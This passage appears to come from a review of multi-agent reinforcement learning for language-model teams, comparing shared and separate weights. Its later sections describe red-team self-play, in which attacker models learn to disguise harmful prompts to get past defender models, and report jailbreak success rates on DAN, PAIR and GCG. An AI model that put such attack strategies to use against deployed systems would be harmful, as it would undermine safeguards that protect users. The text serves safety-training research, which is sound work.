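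Agents that run separately also have to work out what their partners know. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) trains agents with explicit estimates of information they cannot see. This improved results most on tasks with several turns.

None of this requires separate weights. MAPPO also trains with a central critic, but its agents usually share one policy, and identical copies of a language model can run on different machines. Separate models become necessary when the machines have different amounts of memory, or when the agents belong to organisations that will not use the same model.

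### Sharing most of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each role its own behaviour without copying the whole model. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of numbers. If W is one such matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary training can change all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in it. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

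With a rank of 64, B has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, or 3.1% as many as W. A rank of 8 would reduce the share to 0.4%. An adapter is less flexible than training all of W, because a rank-64 adapter can change the matrix's output in at most 64 independent directions.

Each role has its own adapter matrices, B and A, while all roles share the weights W, so training the coder cannot overwrite what the tester has learned. Motwani and colleagues trained MALT this way, so their three models can share one copy of Llama and differ only in their adapters. The same design works for opposing roles, such as an attacker and a defender.

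Role adapters also give up the pooled experience that supporters of a shared model value. Every role can still use what the frozen base learned before team training, but nothing the coder learns during that training reaches the tester's adapter. A developer could recover part of the benefit of pooling by first training the base on every role's experience and then adding the adapters.

Selective parameter sharing instead pools experience among similar agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* describes a method that groups agents by their abilities and goals before the main training begins, with one policy for each group. A team with three testers, two coders and a planner might have three policies, one for each job.

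Selective sharing depends on finding the right groups. In the StarCraft tests in *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it beat full sharing on one map but did about the same or worse on the others. Zhong and colleagues object that using the method well requires prior knowledge of the task. Developers of language-agent teams usually have some of that knowledge because they write the roles, but they may still not know whether a planner and a verifier are similar enough to share a policy.

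Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sorting the agents by giving each one a shared part and an individual part. Their agents choose actions with a Q-function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. For agent i, the estimate is a sum:

Qᵢ = Q_shared + Qᵢ_individual

Suppose the shared part gives "go left" and "go right" a value of 5 each. One agent's individual part adds 1 to "go left", and another's adds 1 to "go right". The first agent then goes left and the second goes right, although most of each estimate comes from the same network. A penalty on the size of the individual parts keeps them near zero unless acting differently increases the reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

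Li and colleagues also reward the agents for behaving in ways that reveal which agent is which. This reward is based on the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory:

I(trajectory; identity) = H(trajectory) − H(trajectory | identity)

H measures unpredictability. The value is high when the team as a whole behaves in many ways but knowing which agent is acting makes its behaviour fairly predictable.

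In a maze game, the influence of the shared and individual parts depended on where the agents were. Four agents start in a central room and collect dots from four outer rooms, and they get in each other's way if they all enter the same room. The individual parts had most influence in the centre and along the paths, where the agents needed to split up. The shared part had more influence inside the outer rooms, where every agent had the same job of finding dots.

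In a difficult football scenario, replacing the individual parts with identity labels made the system perform worse than an existing method with a shared network. Labels alone did not produce the behaviour that the theorem allows there. Removing the penalty also hurt performance, which suggests that the agents could become too different to cooperate. On two StarCraft maps that mainly required similar behaviour, the full design did about as well as existing methods.

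A comparable language team could train one shared adapter on every role's experience, plus a small, penalised adapter for each role. In *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each type of agent instead uses a different region of one network, which allows more varied behaviour without adding weights.

### Training one role against frozen partners

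Developers can also avoid many of the problems of joint training by training only one role. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that divides a task among sub-agents working in parallel. Moonshot trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and keeps the sub-agents frozen at checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training. The orchestrator reads a sub-agent's output much as it would read a search result, and no update makes the tokens in that output more or less likely.

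Moonshot gives two reasons for this choice. The first is that credit is hard to assign. A sub-agent can make a mistake even when the final answer is right, or do good work when it is wrong, so rewarding every sub-agent for the final answer would reinforce some bad work and discourage some good work. The second is that training would be unstable. If the sub-agents changed along with the orchestrator, a way of dividing tasks that worked in one training step might fail in the next.

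Freezing the sub-agents doesn't make the orchestrator easy to train. It can settle into doing all the work itself, so Moonshot adds a reward for starting sub-agents. That creates an incentive to start many sub-agents with no useful work to do, so another reward depends on how many of the assigned subtasks are finished. The total reward is:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_performance

Training gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result. Moonshot also limits the number of steps on the longest path through the work. If three sub-agents take 5, 8 and 20 steps in parallel, that stage counts as 20 steps plus the orchestrator's own step. Starting more sub-agents saves time only if it shortens the longest piece of work.

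Separate models can also make training cheaper, because the orchestrator can train first with small sub-agents, which need less compute, and then with larger ones.

On broad search tasks, the team scored 79.0% for finding the right items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. This shows that the team helped, but not whether freezing the sub-agents was better than training them too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other public industrial system in its pool whose developers explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, so there is little outside evidence to compare with these results.

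Freezing the sub-agents limits the team if they still have much to learn. WideSeek-R1 did best when its sub-agents used the trained model as well as its lead agent, and a team that never trained its sub-agents would miss part of that gain. The orchestrator may also learn to work around the weaknesses of particular frozen sub-agents, and those habits could become unhelpful when the sub-agents are replaced with better ones. One remedy is to alternate, training the sub-agents with a frozen orchestrator once it has improved, much as Wan and colleagues did with their two separate agents.

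## Which arrangement scores higher when the roles cooperate

Most of the systems described so far were trained under only one arrangement. Zhao and colleagues trained the same teams with one policy for both roles and with a separate policy for each, and tested them on nine sets of problems. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, made a similar comparison for a pair of agents that search for documents and answer questions from them. In both studies the separate policies start from the same base model, so neither covers teams of unrelated models.

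### The same teams trained both ways

Each of Zhao and colleagues' teams has two agents. In mathematics, one agent reasons its way to an answer while the other writes a Python program to compute it, and they revise their work until the answers match or four turns have passed. The planning tasks are a 4×4 Sudoku, Plan-Path (finding a path around obstacles on a 10×10 grid), and Sokoban (pushing boxes onto goals). In these tasks, a tool agent writes a program that proposes a solution, and a plan agent reads the program and its output and makes the final decision. The programming tests use the coder and tester.

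Both arrangements use AT-GRPO, which always continues from the best of four candidates. This assumes that a higher immediate reward never means a lower chance of solving the whole task. That assumption is plausible for programs scored on reference tests but less safe in Sokoban, where pushing one box onto its goal can block the way for another.

The team reward and each agent's local reward count equally. The coder's local reward is 0.1 if the program compiles, plus 0.1 if it runs without crashing, plus 0.8 times the share of reference tests it passes. A program that runs and passes half the tests gets 0.6 locally and 0.5 from the team reward, or 1.1 in total. In Plan-Path, most of the plan agent's local reward depends on whether its move lies on a shortest path to the goal. These local rewards give the agents a lot of guidance, but the agents could learn without it. When Zhao and colleagues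 rewarded only final success and correct formatting, the shared 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path and from 96% to 93% on Sokoban, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku.

The separate comparison groups for each agent and turn mattered more. On Plan-Path, the smaller model's team reached 82% with ordinary GRPO and 96% with AT-GRPO and a shared policy. With the larger model, ordinary GRPO lowered the team's score on the CodeContests programming test from 17.6% before training to 10.3%. PettingLLMs' *Ablation Studies*, a documentation page for the same software, reports that grouping only by agent gave 74% on Plan-Path and grouping only by turn gave 52%. These figures need caution because the page's baseline for a team without either kind of grouping is 11%, which is the paper's score for a single agent, and because the page describes 2,000 training iterations while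 the paper describes 150 steps.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each team solved. "Untrained" means the base model prompted into both roles.

| Test | 1.7B untrained | 1.7B shared | 1.7B role-specific | 8B untrained | 8B shared | 8B role-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 19.0 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 16.6 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
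| CodeContests (code) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 13.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 30.0 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 35.9 | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Sudoku | 69.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 72.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 16.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 10.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |

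Averaging the three tests in each field gives the lead of the role-specific policies in percentage points:

| Field | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics | −2.1 | +3.9 |
| Planning and puzzles | +0.8 | +1.5 |

Role-specific policies scored at least as high as a shared policy on every coding benchmark, with a tie on CodeContests for the larger model. Zhao and colleagues report an average coding gain of 3.05 points for the smaller model, which is higher than their results support. That figure equals the average for LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, without the one-point gain on APPS. The gain is smaller for the larger model, but model size may not be the reason, because the smaller model trained on introductory APPS problems and the larger one on CodeContests.

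The results in mathematics are harder to interpret. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The shared policy's lead on AIME24 with the smaller model is one problem, and the role-specific policies' seven-point lead with the larger model is about two. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. OlympiadBench is a much bigger test, so the shared policy's 4.4-point lead there is more convincing. On that test, the smaller model's role-specific policies did slightly worse than the untrained team, while the shared policy gained 3.7 points from training.

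On the planning tasks, both arrangements usually score so close to 100% that they have little room to differ. The exception is Sokoban with the smaller model, where both failed on about nine puzzles in ten.

On most of these tests, training the team made a bigger difference than separating its weights. On Plan-Path, the smaller model went from 10% to 96% with a shared policy, and separate policies added one more point. LiveCodeBench was an exception, where training the shared policy added 1.9 points and separate policies added another 3.1. Two separate policies also have twice as many trainable weights as one shared policy of the same model size. A shared model twice as large would need about as much memory as the two separate ones, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

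*UnityMAS-O* (2026) describes software that lets developers switch between full, partial and no sharing without rewriting the workflow. It also reports that shared training is competitive on question answering and code.

### Exchanging two trained policies

Zhao and colleagues also tested how specialised the role-specific policies had become. They took the two 1.7-billion-parameter policies trained for Plan-Path and exchanged them, so that the tool agent's policy received the plan agent's prompts and the reverse. Accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, which is below the untrained team's 10%. (The main results give 97% for the role-specific policies, so the 96% may come from a separate run.)

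The policies were not interchangeable. Each had either learned something specific to its role or lost the ability to do the other job. That loss could account for much of the fall. The tool agent must write a program and the plan agent must list moves in a fixed format, so a policy trained for 150 steps to write programs might keep writing them when its prompt asks for moves. Zhao and colleagues don't describe what the swapped agents produced.

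The shared policy also reached 96% on Plan-Path, so the exchange doesn't show that separate weights caused the team's success. The shared policy has no second set of weights to exchange, but one set was enough to learn both jobs, since the policy must behave differently under the two role prompts to score so well.

Zhao and colleagues also trained two policies on Plan-Path separately, each working alone, and these scored 11% and 14.5%. As a team, they scored 16%. They too were specialists with separate weights, but they had never trained together. Training in the same workflow accounts for the other 80 points.

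In one Sokoban example, the tool agent worked out a route for the box. Before the agents trained together, the plan agent followed that route itself and walked into a wall. After training, it walked round behind the box and then pushed it along the route. This suggests that training together taught the plan agent how to use its partner's output, which is hard to learn alone.

### A searcher and a generator

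Park and colleagues study a team that answers factual questions from Wikipedia. The searcher writes a query, reads the three retrieved passages, and either searches again or stops, with a limit of four searches. The generator then uses the question and the retrieved passages to write the answer. Rewarding both agents only for the final answer would leave a good search unrewarded when the generator misread the passages, which is the same credit problem that led Moonshot to freeze its sub-agents.

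Their method, DAC, gives the generator a third option besides a right or wrong answer. During training it may abstain by answering "unknown". Let s be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, v be 1 if the generator abstains, and a be 1 if its answer is correct, with each 0 otherwise. The two rewards are:

r_searcher = s × (1 − v)

r_generator = s × a + (1 − s) × v

| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
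|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The searcher no longer loses its reward when it researches a question well but the generator answers incorrectly. It does lose its reward if the generator abstains, which pushes it towards evidence that the current generator can use. The program that assigns the rewards counts evidence as sufficient if a passage contains the reference answer or the generator answers correctly. This test takes little compute but is crude, since a passage can contain the right name without supporting the answer.

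Park and colleagues also reward each search separately. They run the generator on the evidence collected so far and give the searcher the change in its reward since the previous search. If only the third search finds the missing passage, the first two earn 0 and the third earns 1.

The generator can learn to abstain too often, because rejecting weak evidence is easier than answering a hard question. To counter this, Park and colleagues add three distracting passages to evidence that is already sufficient, so the generator also practises answering when distractions are present. Without this step, average accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell by 2.6 points. The trained generator usually abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When Park and colleagues made it answer them, it was right 10.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% on the questions it had chosen to answer.

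Their main system trains all the weights of one shared model. To study sharing, they trained role adapters on a frozen base instead, comparing one adapter for both roles with a dedicated adapter for each. They turned abstention off for testing and averaged the percentage of exactly correct answers over seven question sets:

| Base model | One shared adapter | Two dedicated adapters | One shared model, all weights trained |
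|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 46.6 | 47.2 |

Dedicated adapters did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Their largest gain was on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, where accuracy with Qwen3-8B rose from 45.5% to 49.2%. The shared adapter did better on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B and on MuSiQue with Qwen3-8B. Both sets require combining facts from several documents.

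In the Qwen3-8B training curves, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early on, but the dedicated adapters then overtook it and their lead grew. Park and colleagues suggest that roles sharing an adapter first benefit from each other's experience and later interfere with each other as they specialise. This fits the faster early learning that Wan and colleagues saw with shared weights.

However, the adapters also differed in learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update. Park and colleagues gave the shared adapter ten times the rate they had used for the full model. With Qwen3-8B, the dedicated generator used the same rate as the shared adapter, but the dedicated searcher used a fifth of it. With Qwen2.5-7B, both dedicated adapters used a tenth of the shared adapter's rate. A high rate often brings quick gains and worse results later, so it could produce the same crossing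 curves without any interference between roles. Being able to choose a rate for each role is an advantage of separate adapters, but not the one Park and colleagues propose.

The adapters' sizes don't explain the result. The shared adapter had rank 64 and each dedicated adapter had rank 32, so the total rank was equal and each role had a smaller adapter in the dedicated arrangement. Still, the shared model with all its weights trained beat the dedicated adapters on both base models. A developer who can train all the weights might gain more from that than from splitting the adapters. Park and colleagues didn't test two separate models with all their weights trained.

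Other choices mattered at least as much as separation. In the fully trained model, rewarding the searcher for the final answer instead of using DAC's rule lowered the average score by 1.6 points, and rewarding it only for sufficient evidence lowered it by 2.2. In another experiment, Park and colleagues added special search markers to the vocabulary and briefly trained the model on 30,000 of its own successful search records before training two adapters. With Qwen2.5-7B, this version reached 44.5%, 4.7 points more than the dedicated adapters without those changes. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 46.1%, slightly less than without them.

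### Do overlapping skills favour sharing?

Zhao and colleagues attribute their mixed results to how much the roles' skills overlap. In coding, writing a program and writing a test for it are distinct skills, so each role should lose little without the other's experience and should benefit from specialising. In mathematics, the tool agent has to reason about a problem before it can program a solution, so it should benefit from the reasoning agent's experience.

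The smaller model's results roughly follow this pattern, except on AIME25, but the larger model's don't. With the larger model, the role-specific policies led by 7 points on AIME24 and 4.8 on AIME25, even though the roles and the overlap between their skills were the same as before. Perhaps a larger model already reasons well enough to gain little from the other role's data, so that only the interference remains. Separate policies should then have gained a larger lead in coding too, but their lead there shrank. That comparison is uncertain, however, because the programming problems also changed.

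On Plan-Path, swapping the two roles' policies showed that the roles had come to behave very differently. That should favour separate policies, yet the shared policy scored within a point of them. The scores were too close to the maximum to reveal a large advantage. On Sokoban with the smaller model, scores were low enough to reveal one, but the difference was only 1.5 points.

The explanation is also too vague to have predicted Park and colleagues' result. Their searcher and generator both have to read passages and judge whether they answer the question, which suggests overlap, but only the searcher writes queries and only the generator writes answers. If the early lead of the shared adapter is real, sharing may also help more early in training, when the roles are learning common basics such as output format, than later, when they are learning skills of their own. Which arrangement scores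 higher would then depend partly on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues trained for 150 steps and Park and colleagues for up to 500, so their results may come from different stages of training.

Training one role in a shared model does not always damage the other. After joint training with Qwen3-8B, Park and colleagues updated the shared model for about 100 more steps on the generator's task alone. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points, even though the same weights were still used for searching.

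Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* that separate adapters usually reached higher peak scores in mathematics too.

A fair test of the explanation would measure how much the roles' skills overlap before checking which arrangement scores higher. One way to measure the overlap would be to swap the roles' trained policies. If the two mathematics roles need similar skills, swapping their policies should reduce accuracy much less than swapping the coder's and the tester's. Zhao and colleagues report this swap only for Plan-Path. For now, PettingLLMs recommends role-specific policies for code, a shared policy for planning, and trying both for mathematics.

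## What happens when the roles are opponents

Some pairs of roles have opposite goals, unlike the coder and the tester, who both gain when the finished program is correct. In safety training, for example, an attacker writes prompts to draw harmful replies from a defender, and the defender learns to resist those prompts. Researchers disagree about whether a single set of weights can learn both jobs well.

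### Opposite rewards in one set of weights

As with the coder and the tester, whether training one role helps or harms the other depends on the sign of the dot product of their gradients, and opposite rewards don't determine that sign. Practice at writing attacks could help a model recognise them, and then each role's updates would help the other. But a model that learns to keep harmful content out of its replies as the defender may also keep it out of the prompts it writes as the attacker, so training the defender would weaken the attacker.

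In a cooperative team, damage of this kind would lower the team's score. Between opponents it can stay hidden. Let V be the defender's average reward, which training the defender raises and training the attacker lowers, and let g_D and g_A be the gradients that improve each role. A shared update moves both roles by η(g_D + g_A)/2, so V changes by approximately:

(g_D − g_A) · η(g_D + g_A)/2 = (η/2) × (|g_D|² − |g_A|²)

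The dot product cancels out, so over small steps the defender's win rate in training does not show interference. A rising win rate can mean that the defender is getting stronger or that the attacker is getting weaker. Telling these apart requires testing against opponents from outside the training run.

### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a seed prompt and rewrites it to mislead the defender. Half the seeds are harmful requests, which the attacker should disguise, and half are harmless requests, which it should make look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. In both roles, the model reasons in private before it writes.

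A classifier called WildGuard then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
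| Harmful | Harmful reply | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Smaller rewards encourage both roles to follow the output format and encourage the attacker to preserve the seed's intent. Without harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

The safety guarantee applies to a simpler game, in which a reward model scores each prompt and reply between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. If the defender's equilibrium policy scored below 0 on some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score at equilibrium would also be below 0. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. The defender therefore scores at least 0 on every prompt at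 equilibrium, which counts as safe.

The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues accept is difficult in practice, and if the reward model judges safety correctly. If the defender samples its replies, the proof bounds only its average score on a prompt that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, so high-scoring safe replies could offset an occasional harmful one. The proof doesn't require the two players to share weights, so it applies equally well to two separate models.

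*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) adds that a defender that always refuses can also be at equilibrium, provided the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply earns a positive score. The guarantee therefore covers safety but not usefulness. Constant refusal is less likely in the game that Liu and colleagues use for training, because refusing a harmless prompt lowers the defender's reward. After training, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still answered about 97% of the harmless prompts in one test and 96% in another.

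Opposite rewards also complicate the shared update. Suppose the winner of each game gets 1 and the loser −1, and the defender wins three games out of four. The attacker's rewards are then −1, −1, −1 and 1. The mean reward across both roles is 0, so subtracting it leaves the attacker's one success with no more weight than each failure. Subtracting the attacker's own mean of −0.5 instead gives the success +1.5 and each failure −0.5. Liu and colleagues normalise each role's advantages separately and found this critical to learning both roles in one model.

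They compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions in the table also trained on examples of ordinary helpful replies, to preserve the model's conversational ability. The figures are the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful reply from the 14-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original model | Defender trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
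|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Training against a learning opponent also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. Like MARSHAL's results for games, both findings support training against an opponent that improves, but neither comparison included two separate models that learned together.

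### The case for a separate attacker

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two separate models in a system called AdvGame. They argue that sharing weights entangles the roles' objectives, narrows the attacker's exploration, and can make the attacker refuse to write harmful attacks. They accept that one model might reasonably play both teacher and student in mathematics, where both roles benefit from the student's progress.

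Their other objection is that a finished model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. With separate weights, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private. "Necessarily" may be too strong, since a shared model might write attacks only under the attacker's instructions. But the developer would then have to prevent users from recreating those instructions.

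Paulus and colleagues found that the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so they started the attacker from a version whose safety training other developers had removed. The two roles can start from different versions only if they have separate weights. Still, Self-RedTeam reduced the share of successful attacks on WildJailbreak from 67.5% to 21.4% when it started from the safety-trained Llama model, so any refusals by the attacker did not prevent the defender from learning.

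AdvGame also changes the game by rewarding the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. If the two rewards were instead exact opposites, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame's judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, and the models learn from these preferences through direct preference optimisation. During training, a moving average of each model's recent weights generates the outputs, which smooths out sudden changes.

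The next table shows attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last three rows each change one feature of AdvGame's main version.

| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
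| Judge scores outputs one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The main version of AdvGame is far ahead of Self-RedTeam, but the last row makes it hard to attribute that lead to separate weights. Without the moving average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, although its attacker and defender were still separate models. When the attacker never learned to attack better, AdvGame still beat Self-RedTeam on all three tests. The version with GRPO is the closest to Self-RedTeam, and it leads by only 1.9 points on HarmBench. Its lead on WildJailbreak is larger, but this version differs from Self-RedTeam in the attacker's goal as well as in the weights.

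AdvGame also outperformed Self-RedTeam against some attacks designed for the model under test. PAIR, an automated method, succeeded on 37.2% of attempts against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. GCG, which produces unreadable strings, succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam (23.4%) than against AdvGame (25.3%). AdvGame's defender also complied with fewer harmless requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% for the Qwen model and from 98.8% to 69.9% for the Llama model. With Self-RedTeam, compliance was 98.4% for Qwen and 72.8% for Llama.

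### Two adapters on a frozen base

La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which trains one LoRA adapter for the attacker and another for the defender on a frozen base. Their case against full sharing starts from the shared update. If the defender's score is r for a prompt y_A and a reply y_D, the update follows:

r × (∇ log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇ log π(y_A))

Here ∇ log π is the direction that makes an output more likely. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict in the shared weights, and that the model then drifts towards "self-consistency", where its attacks and defences suit each other and training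 no longer pushes the attacker to find stronger attacks.

This formula doesn't establish that a collision occurs. An attacker with its own weights also learns, as it should, to avoid attacks that fail. Sharing weights means that each role's update also affects the other role. In La Malfa and colleagues' analysis, that effect depends on the dot product of the two roles' gradients, and experiments are needed to determine whether the dot product is negative.

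Their experiments adapt Self-RedTeam's code and keep its source of seed prompts and its judge. The table compares the adapters with Liu and colleagues' shared models, again by attack success rate:

| Test | 3B shared | 3B adapters | 7B shared | 7B adapters | 14B shared | 14B adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
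| DAN | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

The adapters did much better with the smallest model, about as well with the middle one, and worse on three of the four tests with the largest. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart. Another explanation is that training all the weights damaged the smallest model. Its average accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% under Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with the adapters.

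La Malfa and colleagues also ran cross-play tests, which are needed because of the win-rate problem. Each attacker received 100 harmful requests and tried to get them past either the original Qwen model or the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Target | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
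| Adapter | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows keep the target the same, so they are the clearest evidence that the adapters produced stronger attackers. The last two rows change both the attacker and the defender. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from them that the shared model's defender is much more permissive, but the stronger attackers account for much of the difference in success rates. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the adapter attacker's success fell by about half, from 35% to 17%, when it faced the Self-RedTeam defender instead of the original model. The Self-RedTeam attacker's success fell by two-thirds, from 18% to 6%, when it faced the adapter defender instead. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding reductions were a quarter and a third. The adapter defenders may be better, but by less than the raw difference in success rates, and with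 samples of 100, a few prompts can affect the comparison.

The adapter attackers also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens with the smallest model compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues think that length and varied wording largely explain these attackers' success. The difference in style could have come from separating the roles or from training adapters instead of the whole model. Some adapter training runs also collapsed into repeated exclamation marks.

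Both AdvGame and the adapters have direct comparisons with Self-RedTeam, but neither comparison changes only the sharing of weights:

| | AdvGame and Self-RedTeam | Adapters and Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | Same dataset | Same dataset |
| Training judge | Different | Same |
| Attacker's goal | Different | Same |
| What training changes | Two models or one | Adapters of about 1–3% of the model's size, or the whole model |
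| Compute | Separate budgets | Much lower cost is part of the case for adapters |

AdvGame was allowed up to 48 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors and learned from a 32-billion-parameter judge in its Qwen experiments, while Self-RedTeam's judge has 7 billion parameters. A cleaner test of whether opponents should share a model would compare one shared adapter with two role adapters of the same total size, as Park and colleagues did for a searcher and a generator. MAGIC, another system La Malfa and colleagues describe, uses a separate model for each role and updates all the weights of both.

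### What separate weights leave connected

Separate weights end direct gradient interference, but the attacker still writes the prompts the defender learns from, and the defender's replies still determine which attacks earn a reward. If the attacker repeats one trick, the defender practices against only that trick, whether or not they share weights. In AdvGame's experiment with an attacker that never improved, for example, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6% even though the two models were separate.

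Adding opponents can improve what each side learns from. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI system that trains one attacker alongside several different defenders. They call this self-play, although the attacker and defenders are different models. At each iteration, the training program picks a defender and a task, and the attacker can try attacks on that defender before submitting one. Invalid attacks earn no reward. Defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

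In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack, it learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. In one test, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets. They don't report how much variety the extra defenders added.

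Self-RedTeam used a single defender, and its attacks were more varied when that defender learned than when it didn't. A learning defender can keep learning to block the strategy the attacker uses most, while having several defenders makes it less likely that one strategy will work against all of them. A developer could use both methods. Using several defenders doesn't require separate weights for the attacker, since one of the defenders could be the attacker's own model.

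### A proposer that sets problems for a solver

A proposer and a solver are only partly opponents. The proposer writes tasks that the solver finds hard, but the solver learns nothing from an impossible task. Their rewards therefore conflict over easy tasks, but both are higher when some solutions succeed than when none do.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tool use. Its proposer, called the Generator, writes a user's request, a list of available tools, and the correct tool call. The Generator's reward for difficulty depends on how often the current Solver's attempts match that call. It earns the full reward when the success rate is in a band around one half, less when the rate is higher or lower, and nothing when the Solver never succeeds. Further rewards depend on whether the tool exists, whether the call includes every required value, and whether those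 values appear in the request.

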